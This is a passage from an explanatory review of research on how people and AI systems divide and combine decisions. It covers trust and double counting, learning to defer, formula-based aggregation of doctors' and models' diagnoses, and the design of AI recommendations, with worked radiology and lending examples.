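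Under these formulas, double counting can raise the person's expected squared error by at most one eighth. In the yes-or-no version by Kong and colleagues, with even odds and an AI taken at face value, it lowers accuracy by at most about 1.4 percentage points. Larger losses require another factor, such as a treatment threshold far from 50%, as in the example above.

Amin and colleagues conclude that automation eventually wins if AI keeps improving and people do not learn to use it better. That holds only if the AI has access to enough of the evidence. A doctor who examines the patient in person may have clues that no model receives, so an AI that uses all the evidence it has might still not be good enough to decide alone.

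Overlap also matters for the accuracy curve V(x), because the assumption behind the curve typically fails when the person and the AI share evidence.

### Adding trust and fitting the model to data

Kong and colleagues extended their model in November 2026 by adding trust. The person combines the evidence as she understands it, then multiplies the AI's contribution by a factor β. At β = 1 she takes the AI's probability at face value, and at β = 0.5 she gives it half the weight she should. A weak AI then does harm only if the overlap exceeds 1 − β/2. This cutoff is one half with full trust, as before, and three quarters with half trust.

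Distrust therefore reduces the harm from double counting, but it also makes people underuse good advice. At an overlap of 50%, the AI alone outperforms a fully trusting person with AI once its evidence is 1.62 times as informative as hers. If she only half trusts the AI, the threshold falls to 1.41 times. So training radiologists to trust the AI more could make their decisions worse if the AI were weak and mostly repeated what they knew. The radiologists studied by Agarwal and colleagues both distrusted the AI and double counted. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) notes a similar attachment to first impressions among participants who received qualitative recommendations instead of probabilities.

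The researchers fitted their model to ChatBench, a data set in which 643 online workers answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each worker answered alone, stated how confident they were, then talked to an AI and answered again. The AI was either GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b, both from 2024. The analysis used 2,199 pairs of answers, from 315 workers, in which the AI had committed to one option.

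Workers' accuracy rose from 61.2% to 82.4% with the AI. Workers with GPT-4o were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 88.4% for GPT-4o alone. They corrected 51 of its errors but ended up wrong in 89 cases where it was right. Workers with Llama scored 79.5% and Llama alone 78.7%, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Workers gave the AI's information an estimated 28.5% of its rational weight (β = 0.285), or 25.4% by a second method.

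The workers gained a lot from the AIs despite heavily distrusting them, because the AIs were so much more accurate than the workers alone. To see what better-judged trust might achieve, the researchers simulated a rule that picked whichever answer was more likely to be right, given the worker's confidence and the AI's record on the question. With GPT-4o, the rule chose the AI's answer in 92% of disagreements, compared with 70% for the real workers, and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers, who, unlike the rule, could read and judge the AI's reasoning.

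Part of the apparent distrust behind the figure of "a quarter" may be missing information, a problem that Hullman and colleagues also found in many experiments. The researchers measured the AI's evidence on a question by its success rate over up to 50 attempts, but the workers saw only one conversation and never that rate. Someone who doesn't know that GPT-4o always gets a certain question right has good reason to be cautious. The estimate also ranged from 0.22 to 0.37 depending on how the researchers capped success rates of 0% and 100%, though it never came near 1.

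The data are much less informative about overlap. One method put it at 48% for GPT-4o and 37% for Llama, while the other put it at 7% and 13%, reversing which AI overlapped more. Kong and colleagues prefer the second method, which measures overlap directly from how human and AI success vary together across questions. By that method, overlap was about 20% in mathematics and close to zero in moral reasoning. Workers allowed for about a third of the overlap according to one method and all of it according to the other. The researchers could reject only the possibility that workers ignored overlap completely.

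The data also could not test the most striking prediction, that a weak AI can do harm. At the workers' level of trust, harm requires an overlap above 86%, and every estimate was far below that. The fit also treats a four-option question as a yes-or-no one and compares two separate groups of workers, one for each AI. It gives good evidence that these workers relied too little on GPT-4o, but hardly any about how a radiologist would use an AI given the same film she reads.

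### Why no rule works everywhere

A hospital that tries to avoid these problems by combining the radiologist's and the AI's probabilities with a formula needs more than calibration to do so safely, as Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*.

Peng and colleagues consider two or more agents who each give a calibrated probability for a yes-or-no question. A deterministic rule uses only these probabilities to answer yes or no, and the goal is to be right as often as possible. They call a rule *reliable* if, in every possible setting, it is at least as accurate as the least accurate agent. They prove that every reliable rule always follows the same agent, except where some agent gives a probability of exactly 0 or 1. When that agent's probability is exactly one half and no agent is certain, the rule must break the tie the same way every time.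 Neither averaging the probabilities nor following the more confident agent is reliable.

Their proof gives a method for constructing settings in which a rule fails. Applying it to a radiologist and an AI gives these 24 patients.

| Patients | Truth | Radiologist's probability of disease | AI's probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | healthy | 40% | 70% |
| 2 | sick | 40% | 100% |
| 7 | sick | 100% | 70% |
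| 3 | healthy | 70% | 40% |
| 2 | sick | 100% | 40% |
| 7 | sick | 70% | 100% |

The radiologist and the AI are both calibrated. For example, the radiologist gives five patients a probability of 40%, and two of them are sick. Each makes 5 errors alone. For each of the six healthy patients, one gives a probability of 40% and the other 70%. If the hospital follows whichever is more confident, it uses the 70%, which is further from one half. It then declares all six sick and makes 6 errors, more than either makes alone. Averaging the two probabilities gives 55%, which is still above one half, so the hospital makes the same 6 errors.

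The theorem shows that calibration alone cannot guarantee synergy, though synergy is still possible, and the endoscopists in the earlier section achieved it. A guarantee is possible if one agent decides and the other steps in only when certain. If the radiologist decides and the AI overrides her only at 100%, the errors fall from 5 to 3. Near-certainty isn't enough for a guarantee, because a prediction of 95% may be badly wrong among the cases where the other agent disagrees.

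Peng and colleagues identify two other conditions that make it possible to combine predictions successfully. One is that the predictions are independent, which nobody can guarantee when a radiologist and a model look at the same film. The other is having data on how often each combination of predictions and true outcome occurs. In the table, every patient with one prediction of 40% and one of 70% is healthy. A hospital with past records would notice this and could classify all 24 patients correctly.

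The theorem applies only to rules that use nothing but the probabilities, whereas a radiologist who disagrees with the AI can look at the film again. It also judges performance by the number of right answers. If performance is judged by squared error instead, simple averaging never does worse than the worst agent. Peng and colleagues leave open what happens when there are more than two possible answers.

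Later work suggests that the main obstacle is errors the person and the AI share. *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (2026) proves that once their errors are correlated beyond a critical level, no rule based on their answers and confidence can outperform both of them. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on the correlation and finds that current models do not naturally meet them on a range of real-world forecasting benchmarks. Prompts designed to make the models err in the opposite direction from people had little effect.

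### Measuring complementary information in past records

A hospital can estimate what a model would add before any radiologist uses it. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that needs only the person's decision, the AI's prediction and what turned out to be true for each past case. The decisions must come from people working without the AI, because otherwise they already contain some of its information.

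The analyst trains one statistical model to predict the truth from the person's decision alone, and a second to predict it from the person's decision and the AI's prediction together. For each case that the models were not trained on, she finds the best action under each model and scores it against the truth. The average difference in score is the AI's complementary value. This is v(A|H), with the recorded decision used in place of everything the person knew. Swapping the roles of the person and the AI gives the value that the person adds to the AI.

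The substitution matters because a decision records only part of what a person knows. If a radiologist writes "pneumonia" both when she is 60% sure and when she is 95% sure, an AI that separates the two kinds of case will seem to add information she already had. A hospital can reduce this problem by asking its radiologists for probabilities.

Guo and colleagues tested the measure in an experiment where 421 people estimated house prices, first alone and then with one of two AIs. The AIs were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. One used two features that the researchers had disguised so that people couldn't interpret them, and the other used only features people could understand. By the new measure, the first AI could cut people's average error by 4.6 percentage points beyond what their own guesses allowed, and the second by 2.0. In practice, people cut their error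 by 6.2 points with the first AI and 6.0 with the second. When the display highlighted the features behind the AI's complementary information, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points. The measure ranked the AIs correctly, but without the highlighting, people missed most of the first AI's estimated advantage. The researchers had built the complementary information into the task, so it isn't surprising that the measure found it.

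They then applied the method to existing records. In a chest X-ray data set, with blood tests used to establish the correct answers, all five models they tried added information to the radiologists' written reports, and the reports added information to every model. In a study of manipulated videos with 5,524 participants, the AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information value and people's unaided judgments about 15%. The judgments people made with the AI's help contained only about 30%, less than half as much as the AI's predictions.

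Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, ask instead whether the person knows anything that the algorithms cannot extract from their data. They group cases that no algorithm under consideration can usefully tell apart, meaning that within a group each algorithm's predictions have at most a negligible correlation with the truth. If a person's predictions still correlate with the truth within such a group, she must have extra information or use the same information in a way the algorithms can't. The method then uses her judgment only in the groups where it helps.

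People can pass this test even when they are less accurate overall than an algorithm. In one task, participants looked at photographs of groups who had attempted an escape-room puzzle and guessed whether each group had solved it. The best participants were right 67.3% of the time, and an algorithm was right 72.2% of the time. Yet within every set of photographs that the algorithm could not tell apart, people's guesses added information about which groups had solved the puzzle.

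Alur and colleagues also compared how well three radiologists and eight algorithms detected a partly or fully collapsed lung on 500 chest X-rays. Overall, neither side was clearly better. But on 148 of the X-rays (29.6%), all eight algorithms reported a collapse. The published percentages imply that 106 of these patients had one and 42 did not. The first radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 patients without a collapse, but missed 17 of the 106 with one.

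She therefore got 107 films right, the algorithms got 106, and another of the three got 97. But her reading was still informative. Before it, each patient in the group had a 72% chance of a collapsed lung. If she reported a collapse, the chance rose to 79%, and if she didn't, it fell to 49%. But if the hospital considers a miss much worse than a false alarm, a patient with a 49% chance still needs follow-up, so her reading doesn't change the decision.

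The radiologists saw only the films, so Alur and colleagues regard the result as a lower bound on what radiologists could add with the patient's history. But the study used the majority view of five other radiologists as its standard of truth, which could inflate the result, because any reading habit that radiologists share would count as knowledge the algorithms lack.

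## Dividing cases, subtasks and the final say

The hospital can divide the work on its X-rays by *case*, so that the AI settles some films alone and radiologists read the rest. It can also divide the work by *subtask*, with the AI measuring the heart and marking possible nodules on every film while the radiologist interprets the results. Or it can divide the work by *stage*, using the AI either before the radiologist, to decide which patients need her, or after her, as a second opinion. If both give an opinion on the same film, the two opinions must be combined. The radiologist usually does this in her head, but a fixed formula could do it, or an AI system that takes her answer as another input.

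### From Fitts's list to levels of automation

The oldest method of dividing work between people and machines is for the designer to give each function to whichever does it better. In 1951 a team led by the psychologist Paul Fitts, working on air traffic control, published 11 statements comparing the two. Six described what people did better than the machines of the day: detecting faint sights and sounds, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a lot of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning from particular cases to general rules, and exercising judgment. The other five described what machines did better: responding quickly and with force, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it completely, calculating, and doing many things at once.

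De Winter and Dodou (2011), in *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation*, note that researchers still cited the list after sixty years of heavy criticism. They argue that it survives because it meets standards for a good scientific theory, such as plausibility and explanatory adequacy. Meeting those standards does not show that designers who use the list build better systems. Some entries are also out of date, since computers now perceive patterns and store information very well. And the list compares people and machines in general, while whether a person or a machine reads chest X-rays better can vary from one film to the next.

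Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens replaced the two columns with a grid in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000). They split a task into four stages and let the designer choose how much to automate at each one. For the X-ray hospital, the choices might look like this.

| Stage | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Radiologist looks up earlier films | System finds and sorts them |
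| Analyzing it | Radiologist reads the film unaided | AI gives a probability for each condition |
| Choosing | AI lists possible diagnoses | AI's diagnosis stands unless the radiologist vetoes it |
| Acting | Radiologist writes and sends the report | System sends the report |

They used a ten-level scale for the choice itself. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects within a set time. At level 10 it acts alone and ignores the person.

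The designer picks a provisional level of automation for each stage, then checks whether it would leave people overloaded, unaware of what is happening, complacent or out of practice. She then considers how reliable the automation is and how much harm its errors could do. These warnings draw on experiments with people supervising automated systems, and they led Parasuraman and colleagues to advise against high automation of risky choices unless the system is extremely reliable. But the model does not predict which combination of levels will give the most accurate decisions, so a hospital could follow every step and still choose a poor combination.

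### Two recent frameworks

Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, start from three things any team has to do: reason, which includes settling who may make value judgments; remember, which includes knowing who knows what; and direct its attention, so that someone notices when a case is unusual. People and AI systems have different weaknesses at each. An AI system checks routine signals without tiring, whereas people miss them when tired. But people are better at noticing that something is odd, and an AI system can fail with high confidence on something unfamiliar.

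The paper turns this into five design principles:

- Define the goals and the limits, including which actions always need human review.
- Build shared records that show where each piece of information came from.
- Decide in advance what the AI flags, when people must question its output, and what happens when they disagree.
- Give each party a definite role and definite decision rights.
- Train people and AI together, and evaluate how they work as well as how often they are right.

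The third principle is the most concrete. For example, a hospital could send a film to a radiologist whenever the AI's confidence falls below a set level, and require two people to agree before an irreversible treatment. *Fostering Collective Intelligence in Human–AI Collaboration*, a forerunner of the framework, warns that people who rely on an AI to keep shared records of who knows what may stop remembering it themselves.

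For the fourth principle, Gonzalez and colleagues give the example of a bank whose AI scores loan applications while loan officers settle the borderline ones and explain the decisions to customers. But an application is borderline because the AI's score is near the cutoff, and that doesn't mean the officer knows anything the AI doesn't. The framework has no step for checking whether the officer does. It is also largely untested as a whole. The paper reports no new data, and Gonzalez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the existing evidence comes from laboratory studies, small deployments and early prototypes.

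*A Task-Driven Human-AI Collaboration* (Afroogh, Varshney and D'Cruz, 2025) proposes that designers choose the AI's role by rating how complex a task is and how much harm an error would do. For simple, low-risk work such as approving routine time off, the AI acts alone. For work of moderate risk and complexity, such as inspecting infrastructure, it assists a person. For complex, high-risk work such as medical diagnosis, it acts as an adversary, challenging the person's conclusion, and the person makes the final decision. People's preferences can override these ratings, as when parents would rather read a bedtime story themselves.

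The advice is weakest in the middle of the scale, where Afroogh and colleagues rely on work by Dai and Singh. That work found that AI should be used to screen low-risk patients before a specialist sees them, to give a second opinion on high-risk patients, and sometimes not at all in intermediate cases. But Dai and Singh's "risk" seems to be the chance that the patient is ill, since they describe uncertainty as greatest in the middle. That is different from the harm an error would do, and a rule about one can't simply be applied to the other. Afroogh and colleagues also state that people should never work entirely without AI, which contradicts their own advice on intermediate patients. They leave validation in particular fields to future work.

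The hospital cannot determine from either framework which new films the AI should decide. To do that, it needs data on how well its own radiologists and model perform on different kinds of film.

### Learning to defer

In *Predict Responsibly*, Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) proposed *learning to defer*, in which a system learns the strengths and weaknesses of both the AI and the person it can send cases to. They explain that sending the person every case on which the AI is unsure can be a mistake, because the person may do even worse. For example, a model may be poor at recognizing melanomas that lack pigment, but if the doctor is worse at them, the model should decide.

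Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, gave the method its standard form. The system has two parts. A classifier h gives an answer h(x) for each case x, and a rejector r sends the case to the person if r(x) = 1 or lets the AI decide if r(x) = 0. If y is the truth and m is the person's answer, the goal is to make this error rate as small as possible:

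P(r(x) = 0 and h(x) ≠ y) + P(r(x) = 1 and m ≠ y).

The first term counts the AI's errors on the cases it keeps, and the second counts the person's errors on the cases she receives. The best rule gives each case to the AI if its top answer is more likely to be right than the person's answer, and to the person otherwise.

Suppose the hospital has 1,000 films of three kinds, and past records show how often each party is right.

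| Kind of film | Films | AI right | Radiologist right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 600 | 98% | 96% |
| Faint shadow | 250 | 70% | 84% |
| Recent surgery | 150 | 60% | 52% |

The AI alone would make 147 errors and the radiologist alone 136. If the AI handed her every film where it was less than 80% sure, she would read the last two groups and the total would fall to 124 errors. Learning to defer would leave the surgery films with the AI, because she is worse at them than the AI, and the total would fall to 112.

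Real films don't come sorted into groups, so a neural network has to learn the pattern. It can't easily learn from the error rate itself, which jumps as cases switch from right to wrong. Mozannar and Sontag's solution is to treat "defer" as one more possible answer. For each past case, they minimize

−log p(y) − [m = y] log p(defer),

where p is the weight that the network puts on an answer, and the bracket is 1 if the person was right and 0 if she was wrong. The loss falls when the network puts more weight on the true answer and, for cases the person got right, on "defer". They prove that minimizing it leads to the best rule. On a faint-shadow film where the AI gives 70% to one answer and 30% to the other, the three weights settle in the ratio 70 : 30 : 84, so "defer" wins.

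Training the two parts together also lets a small model focus on the cases it will handle. If radiologists will read all the faint shadows, the model doesn't have to learn to read them and can get better at the rest. In one test with 2,000 training images and a simulated expert who knew half of the ten categories, joint training gave 70.1% accuracy, compared with 62.3% when the classifier and the model of the expert were trained separately.

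The method needs past cases that record the input, the truth and the person's own answer, and the person's answers are usually scarce. Mozannar and Sontag took 5,000 photographs with human labels, trained a model to predict when people would be wrong, and used its predictions to fill in the missing human data for 50,000 more. Their simulated person, built from real people's answers, was right 95.2% of the time. When the AI could defer to this person, the system was right 96.3% of the time, and the AI decided about half of the images, with 99.2% accuracy. The older method of comparing two separately trained confidence scores reached 95.1%, no better than the person alone. *Sample efficient learning of predictors that complement humans*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, describes another option, choosing the cases experts label so that a few labels reveal which kinds of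 cases they handle well.

A division that reduces errors overall can still leave some people worse off. Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often harmless tweets were flagged as offensive if they were in African-American English. The gap was 23 percentage points for the AI and 3 for a simulated expert, but 45 when the system divided the tweets between them by comparing confidence scores. Their own method did not reduce this gap significantly. A hospital would therefore have to check how the actual division affects each group of patients, even if it had already checked the model and the radiologists separately.

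### When the division changes the person

Madras and colleagues model the person as a "fixed, unknown black-box", and the calculation above does the same. The radiologist's 84% comes from records made when she read every film, with the faint shadows scattered among many clear ones. Under the new division she sees only faint shadows. She may tire sooner, lose her sense of what a normal film looks like, or report more disease because she knows the easy films are gone. She may also improve, since she reads 250 films instead of 1,000.

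The benefit of this division depends on this assumption. If her accuracy on faint shadows fell from 84% to 66%, the total would rise from 112 errors to 157. The hospital would then have done better to let the AI decide every case or to leave the radiologist's work as it was.

People's accuracy varies. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a study in which 197 radiologists reading mammograms correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy women in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. Their system gives the person's recent record of right and wrong answers to the rejector, the component that decides which cases go to the person, so it can send fewer when they are doing badly. The system outperformed ordinary learning to defer on three tasks, all with simulated experts. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) tracks how much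 work the person has already done and sets upper and lower limits on their share of cases. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) also allows for experts who are sometimes unavailable.

These methods adjust to time and workload, but even a rested radiologist may still read differently when every film is hard. A hospital can find out most directly by trying the division on a small scale, measuring her accuracy on the films she now receives, and recalculating.

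Even if people never changed, learning to defer would have another limitation, because whoever decides a case does so without the other party's information. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which the person and the AI see different facts and each is right half the time. No way of dividing the cases between them can do better than that, but a predictor that uses both sets of facts can. An extreme version is a treatment that is safe only if two test results match. Someone who sees only one result has to guess whether the treatment is safe, even though the two results together would settle it.

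### Combining two opinions by formula

The hospital can collect the two opinions on a case separately and combine them with a formula, which uses both parties' information without asking either to judge the other. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) developed an influential version in *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*. They had 145 people sort blurred and distorted photographs into 16 categories, such as bear, boat and oven, and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition networks sorted the same 4,800 images and gave a probability for every category.

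Their model assumes that each party has a hidden score for every category, and that the true category's score is higher on average. The strength of a party's signal is the size of this advantage relative to random noise. From images with known answers, the model estimates each party's signal strength and the correlation ρ between the two parties' scores, which is high if the same images mislead both. For a new image, it calculates which category best fits the person's answer, her confidence and the network's probabilities.

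When two parties have equally strong signals, combining them multiplies the strength of a single signal by √(2/(1 + ρ)), where ρ is the correlation between the two. If ρ is 1, the second opinion adds nothing. Steyvers and colleagues estimated a correlation of about 0.7 between two people, about the same between two networks, and only about 0.4 between a person and a network. Adding a second person to the first therefore strengthens the signal by about 8%, and adding an equally able network instead strengthens it by about 20%.

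This explains how a weaker partner can be worth having. Using their formula with correlations close to these, a person adds more to a network than a second network would, provided her signal is at least about 72% as strong as the network's. Below that, the hospital would do better with two networks. Steyvers and colleagues accordingly found that mixed pairs beat both pairs of people and pairs of networks only when people and networks were fairly close in accuracy. (This is a stricter test than synergy, which requires the pair to beat only one person and one AI.)

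Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, replaced the model with a much simpler calculation. It multiplies each party's answer by its confidence and by a weight learned from past cases, then adds the results. They tried it on a test in which neuroscientists and three Llama 2 language models from 2023 had to tell a study's real findings from an altered version. The models were slightly better than the experts, yet adding a human improved every combination of models. Without confidence in the formula, adding a human no longer reliably helped.

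Yáñez and colleagues avoided the strongest models because a person may have nothing to add to a far superior one. Today's models are much stronger than Llama 2, so a hospital can't assume that its radiologists would still improve the result. It can check by rerunning the calculation on its own records, which takes seconds.

### Doctors and language models in one vote

Those tasks had a short list of possible answers, but a medical diagnosis can be any of thousands, and two people may use different words for the same disease. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to such open questions. The team, led from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, used 40,762 diagnoses that doctors had entered on an online platform for 2,133 written case descriptions, or vignettes. They gave the same vignettes to five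 language models and asked each to rank its five most likely diagnoses.

A computer first matched every answer to an entry in a standard medical vocabulary, so that synonyms counted as one disease. Each diagnosis on a list then scored 1 divided by its rank, multiplied by a weight for whoever had made the list. Each model had its own weight, based on its accuracy on a separate set of cases, while all the doctors had the same weight. The diagnosis with the highest total across the lists came first on the group's list.

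Suppose two doctors have a weight of 1 each and a model has a weight of 1.2. A first choice scores the full weight and a second choice scores half. The first doctor lists pericarditis and then a blood clot in the lung. The second lists a heart attack and then a clot, and the model lists pneumonia and then a clot. Pericarditis and heart attack score 1 each and pneumonia scores 1.2. The clot wins with 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.6, although it isn't first on any list. Adding scores this way tends to favor the right diagnosis because wrong answers are usually spread over many diseases.

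One doctor combined with one model did better than either alone, and groups of several doctors and several models did best. Adding one of the two best models to a group of doctors helped more than adding another doctor. The five models together outperformed 85% of the doctors, but the doctors could still contribute because they made different mistakes from the models. The correct diagnosis was missing from a model's list in 34% to 54% of cases, depending on the model. In 30% to 38% of those cases, an individual doctor had listed it, most often in first place.

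The groups were simulated. No doctor saw a model's answer, and no patient received treatment. Editors also chose the vignettes partly for their teaching value, which may have left out very common and very rare cases. Zöller and colleagues therefore consider the measured gain an upper bound for ordinary practice. The models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, dated from 2023 and early 2024 and are now far behind the best. Models agreed with each other more than with doctors, especially when they were wrong. That finding should last longer, although it too needs checking on current models.

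### What a formula gains and who answers for it

A formula avoids several errors that people make with AI advice. The doctor forms her opinion before seeing the AI's answer, so she can't lean on it and her mistakes stay separate from the model's. The weights depend on past accuracy rather than on how much she trusts computers. The online workers whom Kong and colleagues studied gave the AI about a quarter of the weight it deserved, and a formula fitted to their records would have corrected for that. A model like that of Steyvers and colleagues also estimates how much the two opinions overlap, which people ignore when they count the same evidence twice. However, this advantage is inferred from known errors. Zöller and colleagues did not compare their formula with doctors who read the models' answers, so their study can't show how large the advantage is.

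A formula also has practical drawbacks. The doctor has to work through every case in full, so the hospital saves none of her time, and a group of five doctors costs five times as much. Zöller and colleagues suggest a cheaper arrangement, in which the hospital consults a second doctor only if the first disagrees with the AI or is unsure. A formula handles broken-leg cases badly because it gives a doctor who knows a decisive fact the same weight as one who is guessing, unless it takes her confidence into account. Even then, it gives her only the weight that such confidence has usually deserved. The hospital has to estimate the weights again whenever it updates the AI.

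The less obvious drawback is a loss of accountability. In the example above, the formula selects a blood clot, which neither doctor considered most likely. If the patient is treated for a clot and dies of a heart attack, the second doctor can fairly say that she gave the right diagnosis. Nobody can explain the decision except by adding up the scores. Gonzalez and colleagues argue that because an AI system cannot bear responsibility, a person should sign off on every consequential decision. Under learning to defer, the radiologist at least makes the decision on each film sent to her and can give her reasons.

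A formula is easier to audit than a doctor's judgment because anyone can inspect its weights and recompute the result, whereas nobody can check how a doctor weighed the AI's advice. An institution could accept responsibility for the formula, as it does for a laboratory test. But the patient would lose a person who believes the diagnosis and can be questioned about it.

The hospital could restore that by showing the formula's result to a doctor and letting her decide. But the result then becomes another piece of advice, which she may trust too little or too much. Because it already includes her first opinion, she may also count that opinion twice. Zöller and colleagues leave it to future experiments to test whether doctors would decide better with such a recommendation.

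## Choosing what the AI shows the person

For each film a radiologist reads, the hospital must choose what to show her from the AI. It can show the exact probability, a coarser signal such as "above 50%", a recommended action, a short list of diagnoses, an explanation, or nothing. It can also show this before or after she forms her own view. Blackwell's result implies that a perfectly rational radiologist who worked equally hard either way would do at least as well with the exact probability as with any coarser signal. Withholding information can therefore help only if she would misinterpret it or put in less effort after seeing it.

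### The exact probability

An exact probability lets a radiologist weigh the AI's assessment against her own evidence and apply a different threshold to each patient. A 30% chance of a fracture may justify another scan for one patient but not for another. In the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, no other display did better than an exact probability when people had to make every decision themselves, though a three-level signal did almost as well.

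The earlier sections described how this display fails when people give the number too little weight or count shared evidence twice. *Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2023) identifies another problem, with the number itself. The number can be calibrated over all films and still mislead the radiologist once she combines it with her own impression. These invented counts for 200 films show how.

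| | AI gives 40% | AI gives 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologist suspicious | 35 of 50 sick | 20 of 50 sick |
| Radiologist not suspicious | 5 of 50 sick | 40 of 50 sick |

The AI is calibrated, since 40 of the 100 patients in the first column are sick and 60 of the 100 in the second. The radiologist's suspicion is also informative, because 55 of the patients she suspects are sick, compared with 45 of the others. But among the patients she suspects, those with a higher AI assessment are less likely to be sick. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, the best way to use both opinions results in 50 errors. A radiologist who sensibly treats both a higher number and her own suspicion as reasons for more concern will make at least 60.

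The paper proves that such cases exist, but the proof doesn't show how common they are. A hospital can look for them by checking the AI's calibration separately for the films its radiologists find suspicious and the films they don't.

### A yes-or-no signal

*Calibrated Coarsening* (Dreyfuss and Hoong, 2025) explains how a less informative signal can lead to better decisions. Suppose a loan specialist dislikes an application, but the AI gives a 60% chance of repayment and has already taken into account everything she saw. She should approve the loan, but she will refuse it if she gives the AI too little weight. Now suppose she learns only that the score is above 50%. Such scores might average 80%, which may be enough to change her mind. However, she now gets the same message about an applicant with a score of 95%, and she might refuse someone she would have approved on seeing the exact score.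 Coarsening the score this way helps only if the gains near the threshold outweigh these losses.

Dreyfuss and Hoong prove, under mild assumptions, that if the designer knew the specialist's own impression of each application, a yes-or-no signal with a well-chosen cutoff would be the best display for anyone who misjudges the evidence. Designers rarely know that impression. When they do not, the theory covers only yes-or-no signals. The best cutoff is then close to the score at which someone with no other information would switch from refusing to approving, provided that the people who follow the signal are fairly typical and that small shifts in the cutoff hardly change who follows it. The theory does not show that such a signal beats the exact score, so Dreyfuss and Hoong tested that.

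The participants were 149 loan specialists with an average of 12 years in the field. After a practice round, each judged 50 real applications from the lender Home Credit, ten under each of five conditions, and earned a ten-cent bonus for each correct decision. The AI was trained on data from about 300,000 past applicants and received all the information the specialists did.

| What the specialist saw | Correct decisions |
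|---|---|
| Application only | 67.8% |
| Application and exact AI score | 69.8% |
| Application and whether the score was above 30% | 68.8% |
| Application and whether the score was above 50% | 73.8% |
| Application and whether the score was above 70% | 66.6% |

The 50% cutoff, chosen in advance using the theory, beat the exact score by 4 percentage points, or about 3 after adjusting for which applications each specialist received. Specialists also decided about three seconds faster with it. The other cutoffs did no better than showing no score, so simplifying a display does not help in itself.

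Even with the best display, people were much less accurate than the AI alone, which would have been right 82% of the time. Approving every applicant would have been right 66% of the time. The signal is therefore useful to lenders who must keep a person in charge, but lenders who are free to automate would do better to do so.

The fact-checking experiment found no such advantage for a coarse signal. Agarwal and colleagues point out that their fact-checkers had information the AI lacked, while the loan specialists did not. This could plausibly explain the difference, because people with their own evidence need to know how strong the AI's evidence is before deciding whether to overrule it. But the experiments also differed in the task, the participants and the number of signal levels, so the explanation still needs a direct test.

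The best cutoff also seems to vary from person to person. Dreyfuss and Hoong predicted from the specialists' past decisions that personal cutoffs would add another 2.5 points and give about 45% of the specialists a cutoff other than 50%.

### Recommendations built around the reader

A yes-or-no signal with its cutoff at the decision threshold is already a recommended action. Designers usually recommend whatever the AI would do if it decided alone. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024), in *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity*, argue that this is the wrong target, because a recommendation only matters if it changes what the person does. If she would have made the same choice anyway, or ignores the advice, it has no effect. The value of a set of recommendations is therefore

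value of the person's own decisions + net gain from the decisions that the advice changes.

The designer should choose the advice for each kind of case based on the people whose decisions it would change, not on the average case of that kind.

In the experiment, 1,083 online participants decided whether to hire each of 25 imaginary applicants. Participants knew the role each applicant wanted, and the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type, from A to E. All the engineering applicants were good, as were 60% of the sales applicants and 40% of the communications applicants. Someone who made perfect use of either the role or the type alone would have been right 76% of the time.

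Most type-E applicants were good, so an algorithm deciding alone should hire them. But participants needed no help with the engineers, and fewer than half of the type-E applicants for the other two roles were good. A "complementary" algorithm therefore recommended rejecting all type-E applicants, on the assumption that participants would ignore this advice for engineers. Two other versions gave no recommendation for types B and C.

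| Algorithm | Type A | Types B and C | Type D | Type E | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | none | none | none | none | 69.5% |
| Predictive | reject | hire | hire | hire | 76.2% |
| Predictive with gaps | reject | none | hire | hire | 78.8% |
| Complementary | reject | hire | hire | reject | 81.6% |
| Complementary with gaps | reject | none | hire | reject | 80.1% |

With the predictive algorithm, participants did only as well as the algorithm would have done alone, while the other three algorithms produced synergy. Participants went against the complementary algorithm's advice more often than the predictive algorithm's (in 25.6% of decisions, compared with 19.7%) but made better decisions with it. A hospital that chose between these two algorithms by how often radiologists followed their advice would therefore have picked the worse one.

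The experiment made this kind of design unusually easy. Participants could look at a chart showing how role and type determined ability, and the researchers screened out the roughly 35% who failed questions about it. Real hospitals don't have such a chart. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest starting with records of unaided decisions and building the advice around the cases people get wrong. This assumes that people follow advice mainly where their own judgment is poor. Their response can also change with the algorithm, because a "hire" recommendation carries little information if the algorithm recommends everyone.

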